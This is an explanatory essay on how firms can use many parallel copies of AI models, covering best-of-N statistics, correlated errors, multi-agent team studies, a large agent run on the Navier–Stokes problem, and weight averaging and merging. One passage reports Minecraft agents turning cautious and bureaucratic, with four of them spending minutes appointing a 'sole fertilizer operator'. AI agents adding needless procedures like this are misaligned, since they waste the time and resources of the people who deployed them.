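*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues, drew attention to repeated attempts. The researchers gave an open-weight model from DeepSeek up to 250 attempts at each fault in a benchmark drawn from real software projects. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, at least one worked for 56% of the faults, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. However, the researchers checked the attempts with the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer facing a new fault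 doesn't have.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 77.2% of a set of software faults with one attempt at each. When Anthropic instead ran several attempts in parallel, discarded any that broke the project's existing tests, and had a scoring model choose among the rest, the score rose to 82.0%, eliminating about a fifth of the failures. Extra attempts help a strong model less, because the problems it still fails tend to be ones it fails repeatedly.

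### Keeping the best of N

Many jobs have no sharp line between success and failure. A letter to the tax office can be better or worse, and the firm might send the best of N drafts, each written by a different copy.

Suppose the drafts' scores follow a bell curve, and call its standard deviation the spread. The chance that one draft beats the mean by more than t spreads shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among N drafts, the best will be near the level that only one in N exceeds, where N × e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives √(2 ln N), so

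expected best score ≈ mean + spread × √(2 ln N)

The approximation is somewhat higher than the exact values. The last column assumes drafts that average 70 points with a spread of 5.

| Drafts | √(2 ln N) | Exact factor | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 78 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 86 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 89 |

The first ten drafts add almost 8 points. Going from 1,000 drafts to 10,000 adds 3 and costs ten times as much. A new model whose drafts averaged 83 would match a hundred copies of the old one on its first try. So once a firm has taken the cheap early gains from extra drafts, it should usually buy a better model rather than run more copies, if it has the money for either.

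This slow growth assumes that results follow a bell curve. In a search for drugs or enzymes, one find may be worth more than all the others together, which makes running many copies much more worthwhile there than for polishing a letter. If the chance of a find worth more than x falls only as 1/x², the value of the best of N finds grows roughly as √N, so the best find from a hundred copies would be worth, on average, about ten times as much as a single copy's find.

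### Finding the right attempt

All these formulas require a way to tell which attempt is best. A good verifier does this at almost no cost, but most professional work has no such verifier, so a person has to read the attempts.

That quickly becomes absurd at GDPval's costs of $86 for reviewing a task and $361 for having an expert do it. An attempt that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p reviews on average to find, so reviewing is cheaper only if

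86 ÷ p < 361

or p is above about 24%. At 1%, the firm would pay an average of $8,600 to find a right answer. Repeated attempts can rescue a weak model only where checking is nearly free.

Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a hundred attempts include one right answer, and a reviewer always accepts right answers but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. The reviewer will accept about five wrong answers along with the right one, so an accepted answer has only about a one-in-six chance of being right. In best-of-N, the expected gain is proportional to the correlation between the grader's scores and real quality. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing from a hundred drafts gains about as much as choosing from six with a perfect grader.

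Voting can be used without a verifier when answers are short enough to match exactly. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the mathematics score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 71% to 86.7%. Voting works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over dozens of different numbers, the right answer wins. But if 45% of attempts make the same error, adding copies makes that error more likely to win. When Brown and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems, the models produced a right answer at least once for over 95% of the problems. But voting stopped improving after several hundred attempts, as did using a scoring model to choose the answer. A tax firm can use voting for the amount due but not for a letter, because no two drafts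 are the same.

### Copies make the same mistakes

The formula for k attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model fit this assumption poorly because they have the same weights and so tend to fail on the same problems.

τ-bench, a test from 2024, measured this by running an agent eight times on each task. The tasks were customer-service requests to a shop. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs. If the runs had been independent, all eight would have succeeded on only 2% of tasks (0.61 multiplied by itself eight times). The actual figure was a little under 25%, because some tasks were easy for every run and others defeated nearly all of them. A correlation of roughly 0.4 between two runs of the same task would produce that pattern. Current models show it as well: in Surge AI's test, GPT-6 Astra left out the warning about the tax-break deadline all five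 times.

A much weaker correlation is enough to undermine the earlier example. Suppose the firm has a hundred hard cases and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average. Every case could have a 1% chance of success, or ten cases could have a 10% chance and the other ninety no chance. In the second situation, the correlation between two attempts at the same case is about 0.09.

| Attempts per case | Cases solved if each has a 1% chance | Cases solved if ten have a 10% chance and ninety have none |
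|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 63 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The columns start the same, so the firm cannot tell from single attempts which situation it is in. In the situation shown on the right, almost everything it spends beyond the first few dozen attempts per case is wasted.

Correlated errors also limit how much averaging helps. If N copies each estimate the value of a business, and their errors have correlation ρ, the average is as accurate as that of N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With ρ at 0.4, the average from a hundred copies is about as accurate as that of 2.5 independent estimates, and adding more copies can't raise it above that limit.

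Using different models helps, but the benefit is limited because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers. Still, a second model can catch a mistake that more copies of the first would repeat, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the tax-break deadline.

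People working separately also make some of the same mistakes, so a panel of human experts is not a set of independent attempts either. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran the results on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different people had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

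### Telling whether a job suits separate copies

A firm can find out most of what it needs from about 50 old cases with known answers, running ten attempts at each. It should then ask:

1. Can a copy finish its share using only what it has at the start? Individual tax returns pass. Two returns for a married couple who are dividing up their deductions do not.
2. Can the firm use the results as they come, or must somebody combine them? If combining takes a tenth as long as one copy would need for the whole job, the speed-up can never exceed ten.
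3. On the cases where the first attempt fails, do later attempts ever succeed? Ten failures out of ten on most of them suggest that the firm needs a different model or better instructions. Ten tries can miss a small chance, though, and even a hundred straight failures leave room for a success rate of up to about 3%.
4. Does checking an attempt cost less than p times the cost of doing the job by hand?

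The firm can use the first two questions to decide whether to spread separate jobs over many copies, and the last two to decide whether to have many copies attempt the same job. Ordinary tax returns suit the first approach, so the firm can run a thousand at once and have its staff review each one as they would a junior's work. A disputed valuation is poorly suited to repeated attempts because the court's answer arrives years later, and a hundred copies will probably have overlooked the same weakness in the client's case.

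## Having copies work as a team

Some jobs don't divide into independent pieces. Suppose the tax firm takes on a company with forty subsidiaries that lend one another money. Interest that one subsidiary deducts is income for another, so each return depends on decisions made in preparing the others. A single instance could do all forty returns in turn, but that might take forty hours, and the early returns would take up much of its context by the time it reached the last. Forty instances could finish much sooner if they communicated, though communicating would use up some of the time saved.

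### What coordination costs

A team of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 possible channels, because each agent can pair with N − 1 others and multiplying by N counts every pair twice. Forty agents have 780 channels, 100 have 4,950, and 10,000 have about 50 million.

Even brief announcements add up in a large team. Suppose each of 1,024 agents posts one 25-token note for everyone else. Each agent then has about 25,000 tokens to read, and the team reads 26 million in total. After ten rounds, the notes would nearly fill each agent's context if it held 272,000 tokens, leaving little room for the work.

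Agents duplicate one another's work if they don't announce what they are working on. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 pieces of work at random, the chance that nobody picks a given piece is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The team would finish about 63 pieces, and about 37 agents would repeat work that others were doing.

The team also has to merge its results. One instance might treat a payment between two subsidiaries as interest while another treats it as a dividend. Each return could look fine by itself. Someone has to notice the mismatch, decide which treatment is right, and correct the other return, along with any others that relied on its figures.

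Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, measured how much of a team's working time goes on coordination. They compared their results with two simple models. Suppose each channel takes up a fraction c of the time of the agent at either end. If all n agents talk to one another, each has n − 1 channels, so the share of time spent coordinating is

c(n − 1)

If the agents talk only along the lines of a reporting tree, the team has n − 1 links with two ends each, and the average share is

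2c(n − 1)/n

which never exceeds 2c, however large the team. In their teams, a manager with one specialist spent 12% of working time on coordination, and a manager with eight specialists spent 30%. For two agents both formulas give c, so c is about 12%. For nine agents the first formula then predicts 96% and the second 21%. The measured 30% is much closer to the tree, so these teams kept the cost down because most members seldom dealt with most of the others.

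The highest-scoring small teams spent 5 to 15% of their time on coordination, and the highest-scoring large teams spent 15 to 20%. Teams that spent much less or much more scored below average.

### Managers, forums and shared files

In the most common design, one agent acts as manager, dividing the job among the workers and combining their results. N agents then need only N − 1 channels, and the workers are unlikely to duplicate work if the manager divides it sensibly. But everything passes through the manager's context. If a hundred workers each send a report of 2,000 tokens, they must wait for the manager to read 200,000 tokens before it can assign more work.

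A flat team has no manager. Its members share a forum where they can post what they tried and how well it worked, and each decides what to do next. This structure suits a search for one good answer, such as the fastest version of a program, because everyone can start from the best attempt so far.

When the product has many parts, the agents also need a way to combine them. Programmers have long used version control for this. The software keeps every past version of a set of files, lets people work on private copies, and warns them when two people have changed the same lines. Agents can use the same software and choose their own tasks.

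Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tried this design with up to 1,024 agents at Microsoft Research. Every agent received the same instructions apart from its identification number, and each repeated five steps:

1. It reads the goal, the current state of the work and recent messages, and looks for something that still needs doing.
2. It announces the part it will take. If another agent has claimed an overlapping part, the two settle the matter by direct message.
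3. It does the work in a private copy of the files, and posts anything it learns that others could use.
4. It checks the result and keeps revising until it is good enough.
5. It merges the result into the shared files, fixes any conflict with changes that others have made since, posts a summary and starts again.

Agents communicate mostly through short labelled notes on a shared board. A note can record a confirmed fact, a claim to a piece of work, a finished change or a failed idea. Agents are told that failed ideas are the most valuable entries, because they stop other agents from spending time on the same idea. Ordinary notes are limited to 100 characters, or roughly 25 tokens. Agents can search the board's full history, so they don't have to keep it all in context.

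### From one agent to 1,024

Zhan and colleagues tested Agensh on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agents can run the original and read its documentation, but can't see its code or use the internet. Hidden tests then compare the two programs' behaviour. The researchers chose the five hardest of the 200 tasks, including the video tool FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc, and gave every team six hours. All the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

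| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | |
| 32 | 26.52% | |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | | 55.06% |

Larger teams scored higher but used much more computing. The researchers started the agents one at a time to reduce clashes over who would do what, so the 128 agents worked for about 700 hours in total and the 1,024 agents for about 4,800. On pandoc, the team of 128 scored 17 percentage points higher than one agent working for six hours, and the team of 1,024 scored four points higher than the team of 128.

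The gain in speed was clearer. On pandoc, the team of 128 had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, when only about 60 of its members had started. The team of 32 reached 30% by one hour and the team of eight by an hour and a half. The single agent had not reached it after two hours.

The agents also worked out procedures that nobody had given them. While 32 agents were rebuilding the programming language PHP, several approved a change before another found a case where it failed. The reviewers withdrew their approval, the author fixed the fault, and they reviewed the change again. In the team of 128 working on pandoc, two agents agreed that the author of a change would test it and then hand it to another agent to check and merge, and others adopted the same routine. In the team of 1,024, some agents specialised in merging. An author would ask several of them at once, take the first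 to reply and cancel the other requests.

Zhan and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the gain of 1.4 points from one agent to eight could easily be chance. The gain from expanding the team to 128 agents is less likely to be chance, because scores generally increased across five different programs. But the study doesn't show that communication produced the improvement, since the larger teams also used far more computing. To find out, somebody would have to compare the team of 128 with 128 agents working separately, or with one agent that had weeks instead of six hours.

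### Ten small teams against one large one

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, running 100 agents separately, as one team, or as several teams that had no contact with one another. The teams had no hierarchy and used a shared forum. The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics processors, filling gaps in a computer-checked proof and finding the source of groundwater pollution. The agents had 12 hours on most tasks. A verifier scored every attempt, and only the best counted. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run cheaply.

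Ten teams of ten agents did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average gain across all 12 was 27%. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. Scores fell on all four when the single team grew from 64 agents to 100. On two of the four, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that had never communicated.

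The best-of-N formula explains most of this. On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, one agent averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The exact factor is 2.5 for the best of 100 attempts and 1.5 for the best of ten, so the formula predicts

100 separate agents: 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8 ≈ 82

ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5 ≈ 92

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Working in teams leaves the firm with far fewer separate attempts, but the last ninety attempts add little to the best score, while a higher average raises it by the full amount. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so the firm has no others to pick the best from. That team needs a much higher average than a small team to compete, and its average was falling.

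The forum posts suggest why. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and in one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. When 100 agents are split into ten teams, a good idea spreads quickly within one team while the other nine are still trying something else. If all 100 are on the same team, they may all end up refining the same idea.

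Teams helped least where the members had nothing useful to share. On one graphics-processor task, nearly every attempt failed, and separate agents did better than teams. On a task of placing advertisements on a grid, ten separate agents already came within a few percent of the best score any method reached. Teams also added less when the agents used a stronger model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams had a clear lead on only two or three of eight tasks.

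Wang and colleagues then replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work, and workers no longer communicated directly. On all three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than both the flat teams and separate agents. In the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the flat teams averaged 76.5. Workers in the managed teams spent time waiting, and a discovery could reach another worker only if the manager passed it on.

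A team with a manager also did badly in customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of three: a manager that talked to the customer, an agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy. Another model played customers who wanted help with flights, shopping and phones. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed basic validity checks and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower than the single agent.

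Yang and Shi were testing a rule that Yubin Kim and colleagues had drawn from 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. According to the rule, extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. But the team was flawed because its manager gave orders without seeing the descriptions of the tools. When the manager ordered a change to a record, its colleague carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. The team also had a token limit. When Yang and Shi removed it, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

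### Why the results differ

Agensh kept improving up to 1,024 agents, while the flat teams in the other study got worse between 64 and 100. The main reason is probably that the tasks differed. Pandoc reads and writes many document formats, so an agent that adds one more format will raise the pass rate whatever the other agents are doing. On most of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the hundredth agent helps only if it improves on the best solution from the first 99. Their proof task was an exception, because each gap an agent fills adds to the score. Teams helped most on that task, where the best of 100 separate agents filled 19% of the gaps and the best of ten teams filled 55%.

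The two studies also held different things constant. Zhan and colleagues fixed the time and let the computing grow with the team, whereas Wang and colleagues fixed the total number of agents. Wang's approach would compare Agensh's 128 agents with about a dozen teams of roughly ten. The large team might still win on pandoc, since the small teams couldn't combine their separate versions, but nobody has tested this.

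Large teams are most useful when time is short. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of various sizes for the model's *System Card* (2026). According to the newsletter Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more brought much smaller gains. But with only two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, though the smaller teams caught up when they had longer.

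Differences in software and chance may explain some of the disagreement. Agents in Agensh could search everything their teammates had posted, while in Wang and colleagues' teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest 100 posts and any the agent hadn't read. A better forum might have prevented the decline. Wang and colleagues also ran each of the largest teams only once or twice per task. If the extra members had made no difference, scores would still have fallen on all four tasks by chance about one time in sixteen.

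This evidence suggests that the work on the forty subsidiaries needs fairly little structure. The returns are separate pieces of one product, which favours a single team over rival ones. If the subsidiaries have sixty loans between them, at most sixty of the 780 possible channels matter. The firm could keep one shared file listing every loan and how to treat it, have each instance claim a return, and require a message only when an instance proposes to change an entry in the file.

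### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026 a team of OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can break down, even when the force pushing the fluid is smooth. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

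OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) puts the successful group at about 10,000 agents working at the same time, on an unreleased model that was well ahead of Astra. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That comes to 13 million tokens per agent, and if all 10,000 ran throughout,

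13,000,000 ÷ (88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens a second

This is an ordinary speed for one instance. The true speed of a running agent was probably somewhat higher, because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems partway through. Thousands of agents seem to have worked at once in this run, unlike in the biology projects, where most were waiting their turn.

Each agent sent about 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. If each message went to one colleague, the run used at most about 5% of the 50 million possible channels. So the agents mostly worked alone and occasionally reported, much as a group of that size should under the tree formula.

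Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI, its staff started separate groups on different versions of the question, asking some to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. The staff also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours.

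The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents from the other problems to this one and gave them the Euler result to start from. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from every group and share them in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such a prompt. The staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

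So people chose the problem, kept the groups apart while they explored, and decided when to pool what they had found. This is close to what Wang and colleagues recommend, plus an exchange of ideas between teams. A firm buying 10,000 copies would have to do this part of the work itself.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to concern the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the two had worked on related problems for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex, and had solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw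 this work before it was released, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Even without access to the work, believing that such problems could now be solved makes it easier to justify spending a lot of money on one.

According to Axios, OpenAI's executives told reporters that the proof cost "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual cost depends on the size of the model it used, which it hasn't described.

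Nobody knows how many of the agents were necessary. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried a smaller team because running thousands of agents is expensive. If the proof required all 130 billion tokens, 1,000 agents working at the same speed would have needed about five weeks, and 100 agents about a year. If most of the tokens went on duplicated work and dead ends that a smaller team would have avoided, the difference in time would be much smaller.

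Brown gave most of the credit to the model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, as Understanding AI reports. He is well placed to judge, and since he specialises in getting agents to work together, he has no obvious reason to play down their teamwork. But nobody ran the experiment that would test his opinion, and it is awkward to divide credit by percentage when the model and the teamwork may both have been necessary. Understanding AI suggests that one instance might have found the proof eventually, so the team mainly saved time. At 41 tokens a second, a single instance would take about a hundred years to write 130 billion tokens.

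The Euler result partly supports Brown's view. A group one hundredth of the size settled an open question in about two days, which suggests the model was strong enough to do remarkable mathematics without an enormous team. However, the problem was easier, and the agents still worked as a team of 100.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that, in general, more agents solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. By contrast, Understanding AI describes work by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, whose teams of agents scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents with plenty of time and resources. Only a team completed one of the tasks. The evidence covers few tasks, so it is still unclear how often a team can do something that a single agent with plenty of time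 could not.

### Training a model to work with others

Most models learned to work alone. Brown said that messages from other agents distracted OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which seemed to prefer working by themselves. OpenAI now trains some of its models in environments with other agents, where they have a shared goal and tools for sending messages.

The company has published few details, but Zarov and colleagues, at General Reasoning, describe a complete method. They started from an open model with 120 billion weights and put copies of it into small organisations, each with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. The agents had a message board, shared files and access to records of one another's work. They practised on tasks from 147 environments under a time limit that rose from two hours to about five. The limit mattered because an organisation that divided its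 work well could earn more reward in the time available. When an organisation did well, training reinforced what every member had done, regardless of how much each had contributed.

After training, an organisation of eight specialists beat a single copy of the same model, Avalon-M1-Mini, on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. The score rose from 23.8% to 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs and from 21.4% to 37.0% on a test of professional work, but fell on two programming tests. On ProgramBench it rose only from 30.6% to 31.2%, which fits the small gain Agensh showed with eight agents.

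Two other models did worse as organisations than alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same starting point without the practice in teamwork, lost 2.7 points on average, and a larger model called Inkling Small lost 5.2. Zarov and colleagues caution that these models may have had trouble with unfamiliar software. Either way, a firm can't assume it will gain anything by putting an ordinary model into a team.

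The researchers then asked how much of the improvement came from teamwork. They made one agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the whole organisation, and it recovered about four fifths of the gain. They also ran eight separate agents and had the same model pick the best answer, and the average score came within a point of the organisation's. The organisation mostly added speed. By the researchers' calculation, it needed about a third of the time the single agent took to write the same number of tokens, and a little over half the time of the eight separate agents, which had to wait for the slowest attempt and then for the selection.

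Organisations of agents need enough time to outperform a single agent. On research questions, they did worse than a single agent when both had three minutes, because they spent much of that time on hiring and planning, but they did better when both had five minutes or more.

Training also changed how the agents organised themselves. At first, every specialist reported to the chief executive. By the end, lead engineers made up 11% of the specialists hired in organisations that built software, up from about 1%. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

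The trained team developed its own managers, but this probably doesn't contradict the finding that managers make teams worse, because the lead engineers were not go-betweens. They spent only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists, and wrote much of the program themselves, while their colleagues tested it and read their work directly. In the managed teams that Wang and colleagues tried, workers could learn about one another's progress only through the manager, and that restriction probably did more harm than having somebody in charge.

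### Busy teams with little to show

Letting agents talk freely has its own dangers. The startup investor Y Combinator and the company Olam Labs put 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol into the video game Minecraft and gave them three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that zombies killed many of them on the first night. The agents then gave up many of their ambitious projects and became cautious and bureaucratic. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

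That is 44 minutes of work to prevent a clash that would have done almost no harm. Agensh's instructions seem designed to avoid this. Agents are to use the coordination tools only when their information could greatly affect other agents' work, and to send a direct message only when two of them are about to edit the same thing. The Minecraft test was one game with no comparison group, so it can't show how common the problem is, but the researchers said it resembled what they had seen among coding agents.

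A much larger group avoided paralysis but was less original than human researchers. Times Higher Education describes a study in which 936 AI scientists worked for 12 weeks in human-run laboratories. Humans set the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designed the experiments and published 936 studies, mostly about AI. In a blind comparison with recent papers by human researchers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour, clarity and the detail needed to repeat the work. But only 20% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Left to themselves, the agents clustered around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

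The agents criticised one another's work and often corrected their own claims in public, but they sent only 9,500 messages, about ten per agent over 12 weeks. In practice, most worked alone, each leading its own study. More conversation might have caught more errors, but it could also have made the agents' ideas more alike, as it did in the large forum teams. OpenAI's staff had dealt with this by assigning groups to opposite sides of the question and asking them to try different approaches before sharing anything. The AI scientists had only a broad theme, and copies of similar models are likely to choose similar questions when left to choose their own.

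## Passing on what one copy learns to the others

The instance that prepared the bakery's return learned that the state tax office requires the supposedly optional schedule, but the other 999 instances are still leaving it off. A lawyer who learns something useful can only tell her colleagues or write it down. A firm that runs copies of a model can have them exchange text, and it can also change the model's weights.

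The deepest method of sharing what copies learn is to average the changes that training makes to each copy's weights. Merging combines models that have already specialised separately. Retraining uses the copies' experience as data to train a new version that replaces them all. The shallowest method gives every copy the same written notes without changing its weights.

### Averaging weight changes

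Suppose two copies have only three weights each. Copy A trains for a while on bakeries' returns, and copy B on software firms' returns.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Copy A after training | 0.56 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Copy B after training | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.12 |
| Change in A | +0.06 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Change in B | 0 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
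| Average change | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Both copies afterwards | 0.53 | −0.23 | 0.10 |

A server subtracts the starting weights from each copy's new weights, averages the changes, adds the average to the starting weights and loads the result into both copies. Each copy now has part of what the other learned, without having seen the other's data. The changes to the first two weights are halved because only one copy made each of them, and the opposite changes to the third weight cancel out. Further rounds of training can build the halved changes back up. But among a thousand copies, a change that only one of them made would shrink to a thousandth of its size, so averaging is a poor way to pass on something only one copy learned, such as the bakery's schedule. Averaging works best when many copies are learning the same kind of thing.

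The copies must also start from the same weights. Suppose two models trained from different random starting points both learn to tell meals from travel. One model uses its first internal unit to detect meals and its second to detect travel, and the other does the reverse. Averaging their weights produces a model in which each unit responds equally to meals and travel, so it can't tell the two apart.

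Even copies that start out identical become too different to average well if they train separately for too long. Suppose a calculation is correct whenever two weights multiply to 1, and two copies start with both weights at 1. After a short time apart, one copy has weights of 1.10 and 0.91, and the other has 0.91 and 1.10. Averaging them gives 1.005 for each weight and a product of 1.01. After a long time apart, the copies have weights of 2 and 0.5, and 0.5 and 2. Each copy is still correct on its own, but averaging them gives 1.25 for each weight and a product of 1.56.

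Conventional training avoids drift by having the copies share their changes at every step, which requires very fast connections. Sending a trillion weights over a 10-gigabit link takes about 27 minutes. If a training step takes ten seconds, copies in different cities would spend nearly all their time waiting.

In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the copies shared their changes only once every 500 steps. The server averages the changes as in the example, but it also uses momentum, moving further in directions that recur across successive rounds. The paper tested the method on eight copies of a small model with 150 million weights, each training on a different part of the data. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of data and computing. Sharing every 1,000 steps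 instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

Researchers have since cut the waiting and the traffic further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) describes a method that divides the weights into 24 fragments and exchanges one fragment per step while training continues. A coordinating program combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for slow copies. If one copy stalls, the others continue, and the stalled copy receives the updates it missed when it returns. Models with up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In simulated runs across eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over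 links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Copies can also do without a coordinator and exchange weights directly with a few others, a method engineers call gossip. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronisation with an approximate kind that keeps the differences between copies small. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these methods, each copy sends only the few percent of its weights that have changed most, to partners that vary from round to round. It records the changes it left out and adds them to later rounds, so small changes that build up in the same direction eventually get sent. With 16 copies, each one sends a fifteenth as many numbers as in a common conventional method. In the main test, which used 32 copies of a very small model (134 million weights), models trained with SPICE predicted text better than those trained with the other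 decentralised methods, and sent less data.

Much larger models can be trained this way too. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that anyone could help train over ordinary internet connections. The model scored about as well as models of similar size trained in single data centres, although differences in data and training make the comparison rough.

These methods pool learning very well during pretraining, when the next token of the text gives the correct answer at every step, but copies preparing tax returns get far fewer corrections.

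### Merging specialists

Suppose the firm has already trained one copy on state taxes and another on foreign trusts. It can try to merge them with the same arithmetic:

merged weights = starting weights + a combination of each specialist's changes

The merged model uses no more memory than one specialist and runs just as fast. But the specialists trained separately throughout their specialisation, so their changes can interfere with each other.

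Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not To Interfere*, measured this with eight image-recognition models, each trained from the same starting model for a different task. The model trained to read house numbers in photographs was right 97.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 41.0% when the researchers added the other seven models' weight changes to it. They traced the drop to ordinary training, which rewards each model for doing its own task well but doesn't limit how its weight changes affect other tasks.

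To remedy this, the researchers train each specialist a little more before merging. The specialist learns to keep giving its current answers on its own task and to answer as the starting model did on the other tasks. When they added the seven adapted sets of changes instead, the house-number specialist kept an accuracy of 94.9%. The method needs examples of every task, but not the correct answers.

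Language models also lose skill when they are merged. In *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026), merged models trailed their specialists by 12.13 points on average, and by 5.77 after a repair that required no training. The best specialists don't always produce the best merged model. For merging methods that discard many of the changes from training, *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) recommends training each specialist past the point where it performs best by itself.

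An average score can hide a large loss in one subject. If a merged model gains three points in each of four subjects and loses twelve in a fifth, its average stays the same, but clients who ask about the fifth subject get much worse advice. *ResMerge* (2026) therefore reports the largest loss of any single skill as well as the average. A tax firm should test the merged model on foreign trusts separately. If it does badly, the firm can keep both specialist models and send each client to the right one, which uses more memory but loses no skill.

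### Retraining on the firm's own work

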